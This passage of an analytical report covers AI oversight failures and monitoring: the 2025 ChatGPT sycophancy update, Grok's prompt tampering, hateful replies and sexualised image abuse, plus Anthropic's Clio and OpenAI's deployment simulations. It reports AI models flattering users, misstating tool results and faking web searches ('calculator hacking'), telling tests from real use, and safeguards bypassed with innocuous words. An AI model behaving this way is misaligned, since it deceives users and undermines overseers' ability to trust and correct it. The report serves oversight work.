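| Outsiders | 456 | 24 | 5.3% |

The study calls this a seventeenfold difference and suggests that internal monitoring may be the most effective single measure. But the comparison is partly circular, because the detection method was one of the two factors in the Article 72 rating. If a company's own monitoring found the problem, that counted as evidence of monitoring.

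If a program rates an incident as compliant when the company detected it or when the reports contain a monitoring keyword, it will rate all internally detected incidents as compliant. If 5% of reports contain a keyword, regardless of who detected the incident, it will rate only 5% of the other incidents as compliant. The study's actual rule must have been more complicated, since three of the 24 internally detected incidents were rated non-compliant, but the paper doesn't explain how the program combined the two inputs. The reported significance test (p < 0.001) shows that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap created by the coding rule would also be statistically significant.

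The same study also rated the incidents against a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk. This comparison is less circular because the rating used a wider range of evidence, such as whether the company had corrected or withdrawn the system, though it still included monitoring evidence. Of the internally detected incidents, 95.8% showed high or moderate alignment with the framework, compared with 58.1% of the others. The ratio between the two groups was less than 2, down from about 17 on the earlier measure.

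The database also leaves out most of the problems that monitoring is meant to catch. In a hypothetical case, companies have 10,000 problems with their systems and find 9,000 of them first. They fix nearly all of these quietly, so only 24 become public and enter the database. Outsiders find the other 1,000, of which 456 enter the database. Companies would then have detected 5% of the problems in the database, but 90% of all problems. The true share could be far lower than 90%, but nobody can work it out from the database. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise this bias, and add that companies with good monitoring may simply be better run in other ways.

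The study does support the narrower conclusion that when an AI failure becomes public, an outsider has usually found it. The companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of the incidents, mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Providers should therefore make it easy for users, applicants and researchers to report problems, and include those reports in their monitoring plans.

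Authorities could test Article 72 better by sampling systems instead of starting from incidents. Once providers have to enter recruitment systems in the EU database, an authority could pick 100 at random and ask each provider for its monitoring plan, its last three months of data and one change it had made as a result. The sample would include providers that nobody had complained about.

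## ChatGPT in April 2025 and Grok in 2025 and 2026: faulty updates that reached users

In the European example, a faulty update to recruitment software marked down parents for five weeks before a recruiter noticed. People can notice a fault in a popular chatbot much sooner, but it can also affect millions of users in a few days. OpenAI and xAI both had to reverse or restrict faulty changes to their chatbots in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI reviewed and approved its ChatGPT update although some testers had doubts. At xAI, somebody bypassed the review of one change to the chatbot Grok, and two later changes reached the public with serious faults.

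### OpenAI's checks before release

In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind it, in a year, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before each release:

- In offline evaluations, staff ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
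- In spot checks, experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether it behaved well. They called these "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. They also included high-stakes questions, for example about suicide or health.
- For the most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and asked people inside and outside the company to attack the model.
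- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it.

If a model fails a launch-blocking check, staff must fix the problem before release. OpenAI's launch-blocking checks mostly concerned malicious users. It also tested for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

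### How the model learned to flatter

The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their real interests. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For example, a sycophantic model might praise the courage of a user who plans to put all his savings into a doubtful business, instead of asking what he would live on if it failed.

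The problem came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

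In a simplified example with hypothetical numbers, the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one, and each answer's total score is a weighted average of the main signal and the thumbs signal.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, weights 80/20 | Total, weights 60/40 | Total, weights 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

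Suppose engineers start at 80/20 and consider two changes, each of which moves 20 points of weight to the thumbs signal. If they test either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, but with both changes the flattering answer scores higher and training pushes the model towards it.

The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was also that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

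### Why the results looked good

Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI had a governance requirement on sycophancy but no release test for it. The company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had also discussed the risk, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

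Average approval is a poor substitute for such a test, because it can rise while a small share of conversations becomes harmful. Suppose 2% of conversations are about a risky personal plan, and a conversation counts as harmful if the model encourages a dangerous one:

| Type of conversation | Share of total | Approval, old version | Approval, new version | Harmful, old version | Harmful, new version |
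|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 98% | 80% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Risky personal plans | 2% | 50% | 70% | 5% | 30% |
| **All** | **100%** | **79.4%** | **83.7%** | **0.1%** | **0.6%** |

Approval rises by about four points, while harmful conversations increase from 1,000 to 6,000 in every million. Even if every user in those 6,000 conversations disapproved, average approval would fall by at most 0.6 points and the new version would still score higher. Many of them would approve, because the model had told them what they wanted to hear. They rate the answer seconds after reading it, long before they learn how the plan turned out. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

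In this example, an A/B test with 10,000 conversations on each version would contain about 10 harmful ones on the old version and 60 on the new. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. OpenAI would already have the evidence, but would find it only by reading a sample of the conversations or using software to classify them.

### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI launched the update, which had good results, even though a few testers felt uneasy about it. A week later, it said launching had been "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a software developer's commentary on OpenAI's account, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the testers' concerns. In bank supervisors' terms, the testers had the competence to provide effective challenge but lacked the influence.

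Still, "slightly off" is a weak signal, and a company that stopped every update over a vague doubt would release very little. Testing the doubt would have been better. The testers could have picked 20 conversations that felt wrong, and their colleagues could have run both versions of the model on several hundred similar ones, which might have taken a few days.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
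| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model's behaviour is not acceptable |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation. Changing it is much faster than replacing the model, so the company used a prompt change to contain the problem while engineers prepared the rollback.

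OpenAI detected the problem after about three days, from internal signals and users' feedback, and users had the old version back after about five. That is quick compared with the lender's 28 weeks. But OpenAI had expected the update's effect to be subtle and so had not announced it. Users who noticed more praise than usual therefore had no reason to suspect a new version.

### What OpenAI promised

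OpenAI promised several changes to its release process on 2 May 2025:

- Behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and a bad personality can block a launch. This applies even if the evidence consists only of indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Spot checks count for more in the final decision.
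- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because it would have allowed the testers' doubts to stop the April update. It is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, because they can see whether OpenAI publishes release notes but not whether it has blocked a launch. A later model that flatters users less would not prove that OpenAI had kept the promise, since better training could have the same effect without any change in how OpenAI decides on launches.

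The May account is evidence of what OpenAI intended, but only records of later launches could show whether it followed through. Each record would need the test results, any objections from testers, the name of the person who approved the launch and that person's reasons for overruling any objection. An auditor could then check whether an objection about behaviour had ever delayed a release. If none had in two years, OpenAI would need to explain why, like the bank whose validators passed 60 models in a row.

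The promise also leaves OpenAI to decide how much unease is enough to stop a launch. Without a rule set in advance, managers would face the same choice as in April, with favourable numbers and pressure to release.

### Grok's unauthorised prompt change in May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops Grok. On the social network X, which Musk also controls, people can put a question to the @Grok account in a thread, and everyone who can read the thread sees the answer.

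At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for Grok's account without authorisation. Grok then posted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online reported that, according to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's internal policies. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), xAI said that the person who made the change had circumvented its existing code review, but did not disclose who it was.

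Users could see the problem because the replies were public. In a statement dated 16 May, the company said the incident had happened the day before, so it probably lasted less than two days.

xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that this was not the first such explanation. In February 2025, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change. After February, the company had every reason to make its review impossible to skip.

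### Antisemitic replies in July 2025

xAI did publish the prompts, which allowed journalists to follow what came next. Over the 4 July weekend, the company added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI also updated some of the code that Grok relied on. For the next 16 hours, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Grok posted antisemitic messages in public. It praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

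xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July. It blamed "deprecated code", meaning old code that should no longer have been in use, which had made Grok susceptible to the posts of X users, including extremist ones (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). Musk gave a different explanation the next day. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. Both explanations may be partly right, since the old code could have fed Grok extremist posts that its training had left it too ready to imitate. In that case, removing the code took away the trigger but not the weakness.

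Publishing prompts helps outsiders explain a failure, but it can't prevent one if the company starts using a new prompt before anyone has had time to object. Reading the prompt also would not have revealed the fault xAI blamed, which was in other code. If the monitoring team xAI promised in May was already working, it took a long time, 16 hours, to stop posts that any reader would have recognised as unacceptable.

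### Sexualised images from December 2025

The third failure, which involved pictures, was much more harmful. The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses.

The @Grok account had been able to edit photographs since about April 2025. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Users soon found that harmless-sounding words such as "floss" got past the safeguards, and had Grok make sexualised images of real women and children.

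X and xAI became aware of this on 28 December, after people had raised concerns in public. On 8 January xAI stopped the @Grok account from responding to such requests and limited its image generation to paying users. It extended the block to its other versions of Grok on 14 January. Detection therefore took only four or five days, but containment took another 11 days for the @Grok account and 17 for the rest. Escalating a warning is of little use if the person at the top does not take it seriously, and Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reported that Musk had at first laughed off the trend.

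The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the exact number. Grok produced all of these images after the companies knew about the problem.

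The companies' own figures are much less informative. By March 2026, X had removed 126 posts that users in Canada had reported, but this count is of little use for estimating how many images existed. xAI had no reliable method for counting harmful images from its separate Grok app and website. X said its measures had cut violations by about half, but investigators could not determine how many violations there had been before.

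Both companies had assessed the privacy risks beforehand. X's assessment covered the December 2024 image model, and X did not update the assessment for the more capable July 2025 model until March 2026. xAI recognised that people could use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation, but considered the risk low. It did not assess the @Grok account separately, because it saw the account as only another way for users to reach existing features. The investigators rightly disagreed, since the account also published the results. In its revised assessment, X cited the December incident as evidence that its response protocol was effective.

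Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three yearly risk reports that EU law requires of X mentioned Grok. One of them called the spread of child abuse material a low risk. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### What regulators have decided

By early December 2026 the image scandal had led to many official actions but few decisions.

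In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken the law, because they had not obtained valid consent from the people in the images and a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could prove that the safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to other measures, including an independent yearly audit. The commissioner considered the matter unresolved because the companies had described new safeguards but had not shown that they worked. The commissioner used the case to ask for the power to fine companies and issue binding orders, according to a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

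A Dutch court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making nude images of people without their consent or pay €100,000 a day, up to a maximum of €10 million, as reported in The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images*. The non-profit Offlimits had brought the case and presented evidence that cast doubt on whether xAI's fixes worked. The judge wanted the threat of a fine to ensure that the companies "actually do what they claim to be striving for".

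The regulators with the largest potential fines have yet to decide. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. Among other things, it is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, as UK law requires (Ofcom (2026)). According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. That month, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

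The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Vergnolle still described the case as undecided on 3 December. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week, and she questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the ones it has. Her doubt seems reasonable, given that the case was still undecided nearly a year after the images appeared.

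In the United States, California's attorney general demanded on 16 January that xAI stop. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, naming X, the xAI companies and SpaceX, which took over their parent company in February 2026. The states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Virginia seeks up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon's law allows up to $25,000. X's safety team replied that it prohibits such images, that users deliberately got around its safeguards, and that it has since tightened them. Users may have done so, but the safeguards need to withstand deliberate misuse.

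### Change control, and which failures it would have stopped

Change control is a set of rules for altering a system that people are already using. For a chatbot, it has four main parts.

First, the company stores every version of the system prompt with its author, date and purpose, so that staff can see what changed. It should do the same for the model, the filters and the surrounding code, since any of them can alter the chatbot's behaviour.

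A second approver then checks each change before it takes effect. Software has to enforce this rule by rejecting any change that only one person has approved. If an engineer can still edit the live prompt directly, the rule works only when that engineer chooses to follow it.

In a staged release, the company gives the change to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. It decides beforehand which results will stop the rollout. Rollback means returning to the last version that worked, which requires a saved copy, a tested procedure and someone on duty with the authority to use it.

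| Failure | Second approver | Staged release | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | No; OpenAI reviewed the update and approved it | Only with a measure of sycophancy | Worked, within about a day |
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes, if software had enforced it | Probably, if the author could not skip it | Could shorten it |
| Grok, July 2025 | Perhaps | Yes, with monitoring of replies | Could shorten it |
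| Grok images, from December 2025 | Perhaps | Doubtful | Not by itself |

OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 ChatGPT update was already a small staged release, and its results favoured the update. Adding more stages with the same measurements would have produced similarly favourable results. OpenAI needed a sycophancy test that could block the launch.

In Grok's May failure, one person changed a prompt in the middle of the night. The simple remedy is to require a second person to approve such changes, which would have stopped this one unless a colleague had agreed to it.

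In July a second approver might have seen nothing wrong, because old code can look harmless until it runs. The approver might also have agreed with the aim of the instruction about political incorrectness, which xAI published. A trial on 1% of replies would have been more useful than a second approver. Grok's messages were so extreme that a simple filter for praise of Hitler, or one employee reading the replies, could have stopped the release within an hour.

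The image failure fits this scheme least well. A trial among a few thousand users might have missed the problem, because much of the abuse spread as people copied one another's requests in public. Undoing the December change would not have been enough either, because even without the button, users could still have asked the @Grok account to edit a photograph, as they had been able to do since spring. xAI needed people to try to misuse the tool before its release, and a separate switch that could turn off all editing of photographs of real people on the first day.

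### Is quick correction good enough?

A company can reasonably argue that it should release updates and correct them fast. OpenAI wrote that its tests will not catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. Delaying an update also keeps its improvements, such as better answers about health, from users. If the faults are mild, and the company finds them in three days and removes them in one, users may be better off than with months of testing.

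However, this arrangement exposes users to harm from faults that haven't yet been detected, while the company saves the cost of testing. ChatGPT's users did not agree to take part in a trial, and most could not have known there was one. If someone lost savings by acting on the faulty model's advice, restoring the old model doesn't return the money.

Exposing fewer people to the new version would make the arrangement fairer. In the approval example, with a million conversations a day, the new version adds 5,000 harmful ones daily, or 20,000 over four days. If only 1% of conversations had used it during that time, it would have added 200. But this works only if someone is counting harmful conversations. Otherwise, the update still goes to everyone on the fifth day.

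Many of the people Grok harmed had never used it. Someone had taken their photograph from X, and they could not protect themselves by changing a setting or returning to an earlier version. Nobody can recall an image once others have copied it. xAI had identified this kind of misuse in its own risk assessment, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that safeguards at launch would likely have prevented the harm at a comparable cost. Correcting problems quickly after release is sensible for a chatbot that has become too flattering, provided that the company tells users about the update and tries it on volunteers first. But a company should have to prove that its safeguards work before it releases a tool that can digitally undress strangers.

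## Finding unexpected behaviour in live conversations

Grok's worst answers appeared in public, and ChatGPT's flattery was obvious enough for users to complain within days. A less obvious fault can go unnoticed for months in private conversations. Staff can't read every conversation, because people send millions of messages a day, often about private matters such as health, money or work. Filters for known problems don't catch problems nobody has thought of yet.

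Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, built a tool called Clio to look for unexpected behaviour in live conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool uses AI models to sort conversations into groups and describe each group. Analysts can then look for surprising patterns without reading the conversations.

### How Clio works

Suppose a user asks Claude to improve her CV for a nursing job and pastes in her name and address. Her conversation is one of 100,000 in a random sample.

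1. Extract attributes. A small, cheap model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Here it might write "improve a CV for a nursing job". Ordinary software records simpler attributes, such as the number of messages.
2. Embed. Another model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
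3. Cluster. An algorithm called k-means groups summaries with similar numbers. The nurse's request joins other requests for help with CVs.
4. Suppress small groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because its description might identify someone.
5. Summarise. A larger model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a short description. A further automatic check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.
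6. Explore. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories and displays them on a map. Analysts can colour the map by language, for example, or by the share of requests that Claude refused, and look more closely at anything odd.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, so a developer can afford to do this often.

Analysts don't need to know in advance what they are looking for, but the questions in the first step limit what they can find. If Claude had been inventing qualifications for job applicants, a map of users' tasks would show only an ordinary group such as "Help with CVs". Analysts would need to include a question about Claude's own conduct to find the problem.

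### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It assigned 84% correctly in a second set about harmful subjects. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some topics.

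These figures show that Clio is good at identifying what people talk about. They provide little evidence of how well it finds misbehaviour by the model, because the 2024 tests did not cover such judgements. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to cite the figures as evidence of this.

To test privacy protections, Anthropic had a model check 5,000 conversations for information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. The model found such information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of their summaries and none of the descriptions of conversation groups that analysts see. It was right on 98% of a separate set of test examples.

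Outside researchers disagree about how far to trust these protections. In 2026, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published group descriptions and failed. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) extracted private details from a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical chats, and concluded that layers of filters are not enough without formal guarantees. Anthropic considers their attack, which requires planting conversations in the sample, too difficult to be a serious risk in practice.

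### What Anthropic has used it for

Clio has most clearly succeeded at finding misuse by people. In one case, it revealed a large group of conversations from many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic could not anticipate every risk, so it also used Clio after the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections.

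Safety investigations follow different privacy rules from research. Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. They review the evidence before acting, because a suspicious group may include innocent users.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. In a 2026 pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing the raw text. Anthropic refers any policy violations found in such studies to its Safeguards team.

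The pilot also exposed a weakness in the method. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong, the model that reads the conversations will find a fault, however small, in every one. It may describe agreeing with the user as "uncritical sycophancy", for example. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading groups. Researchers can reduce the problem by letting the model answer "nothing notable", but they can't check the results against the conversations because they aren't allowed to read them.

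### Classifiers and user reports

Group sizes are also a poor measure of how common a problem is, since two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends counting a known problem with a classifier, a program that checks every conversation for one fixed thing, such as sexual content. A developer can then compare this month's rate with last month's, but only for behaviours that someone has already defined.

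Clio and Anthropic's safety classifiers are useful checks on each other. Tamkin and colleagues compared the groups of conversations that Clio rated as worrying with those that the classifiers flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

User reports can reveal problems that no classifier covers, but only if users notice something, dislike it and report it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to learn more from users' reactions. AI models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, work out whether ChatGPT caused the change, and then group the faults they find.

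In one conversation, a user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake could be confirmed only after the user ran the code and complained. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's Model Spec, including some that users appeared not to notice.

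A search that starts from unhappy users will miss faults that people enjoy, such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Developers should therefore also examine a random sample of all conversations.

### Replaying past conversations before release

All these methods find a fault only after it has reached users. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published an early account of a way to look for faults before a model's release by using real conversations to test it. The full version is in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

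Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next answer. Other models search these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. OpenAI uses these counts to forecast how often each kind will occur after release. Once the model is in use, OpenAI repeats the count on the model's real conversations to check the forecast.

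The method also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of conventional tests.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. That test covers only forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of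 these changes (92%), and the existing test correctly predicted seven (54%).

The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. These are four of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
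| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The first forecast correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The third would have badly misled managers who relied on it, because it predicted that made-up facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT that OpenAI knew of over the period. Williams and colleagues found that a simulation would have revealed it before that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which OpenAI already knew about when it ran the check. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation did not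 reproduce the real software closely enough.

Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation came closer than that assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot. Those are the most important ones to get right, but a developer doesn't know before release which they will be.

The published forecasts were also not available when OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.4. OpenAI had registered predictions before the release, then improved the simulation and revised them afterwards. The team had not yet looked at the real results, so it could not have fitted the revised forecasts to them.

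Replaying conversations is harder for agents because they edit files and use websites. An unreleased model could do real damage on live systems, so OpenAI had a second model imitate how the files and websites would respond. When this second model had access to past responses and a copy of the original code, another model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

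Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that forecasts based on it were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. The forecasts were much less accurate for behaviours linked to agents, because these older conversations contain little agentic work.

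### How many conversations reveal a rare behaviour

Any method based on samples can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that one random conversation does not contain it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* conversations contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must equal 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

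The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| The behaviour occurs in one conversation in | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A behaviour that appears in one in a million conversations would appear 100 times a day in a chatbot that has 100 million conversations daily. If the behaviour is encouraging suicide, the developer needs to know about it.

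The formula holds only if the developer recognises the behaviour whenever it appears in the sample. A developer whose checks catch only half the cases needs twice as many conversations. A single odd answer may also look like an accident, so the developer needs to see several to recognise a pattern. When Williams and colleagues searched for new misbehaviour, they assumed that they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only behaviours more common than about one in 35,000.

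Clio needs even more data because it discards small groups. If a group must contain at least 50 conversations, a behaviour that occurs in one in a million conversations would reach that minimum only in a sample of about 50 million, and only if Clio put all 50 cases in the same group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

A developer can use a smaller sample if it knows which conversations are likely to contain the behaviour. Suppose 1% of conversations are about self-harm, and 90% of cases of the behaviour occur in them. The behaviour is 90 times as common in those conversations as overall, and sampling about 33,000 of them would be enough. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimated rates afterwards. But this works only if someone has guessed correctly where the behaviour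 occurs, which is difficult for a problem nobody has anticipated.

### A thousand false alarms for each true case

Once a developer knows about a rare behaviour, it can run a classifier on every conversation instead of a sample. The difficulty is then the number of false alarms. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of true cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other conversations. In a million conversations with one true case, it produces:

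- true alarms: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1
- false alarms: 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About one alarm in a thousand is real. The first Epic sepsis model was much less accurate, yet one in eight of its alarms was real, because sepsis is far more common than this behaviour.

If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, finding one true case takes about 83 hours. At 100 million conversations a day, the developer would need more than 1,000 people to read about 100,000 false alarms daily. Reviewers who see a thousand harmless conversations in a row may also start to dismiss alarms without reading them properly, as some doctors did with the sepsis alerts.

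A second, more careful model can check the alarms first. If it also catches 99% of true cases and wrongly passes only 1% of the false alarms, the thousand false alarms fall to ten. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because two models tend to make the same errors. For example, both might mistake a Dungeons & Dragons battle for a real threat.

Developers can also group flagged conversations by topic, as Anthropic did with Clio. A reviewer who reads a few conversations from a group of 300 about Dungeons & Dragons can set the group aside and spend the time on stranger conversations. This carries a small risk of missing a real threat among the 300.

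### What developers cannot see

Anthropic promises users that employees studying usage with Clio have no access to raw conversations. This protects people who have told a chatbot about an illness or a debt, but it also means a researcher who finds an unusual group of conversations can't open one to see what happened. Anthropic's safety staff can open conversations under strict controls to investigate a suspected violation. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided someone outside the safety team checks how often they do so.

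Business customers are harder to monitor. Anthropic has agreed not to retain some customers' data, and Clio excludes trusted organisations with such agreements, even from safety investigations. OpenAI's forecasts exclude its business product ChatGPT Enterprise, software that customers build on its models, conversations with attached files, and users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The results therefore describe ordinary chats better than they describe a bank's or hospital's use of the same model.

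When the developer keeps no data, the deployer has to do the monitoring. If the lender from the first section built its complaint tool on such a developer's model, only the lender could discover that the tool was misreading letters in Spanish. Deleting data also rules out later searches, such as the one Anthropic made of its stored evaluation records in 2026.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually see even less. A copy on a user's own computer sends nothing back, and a company that hosts the model for others can monitor only its own customers. Developers can still replay public conversations before release and ask users to report faults. But they can't measure what happens after release or withdraw downloaded copies, so they have more reason to test thoroughly beforehand.

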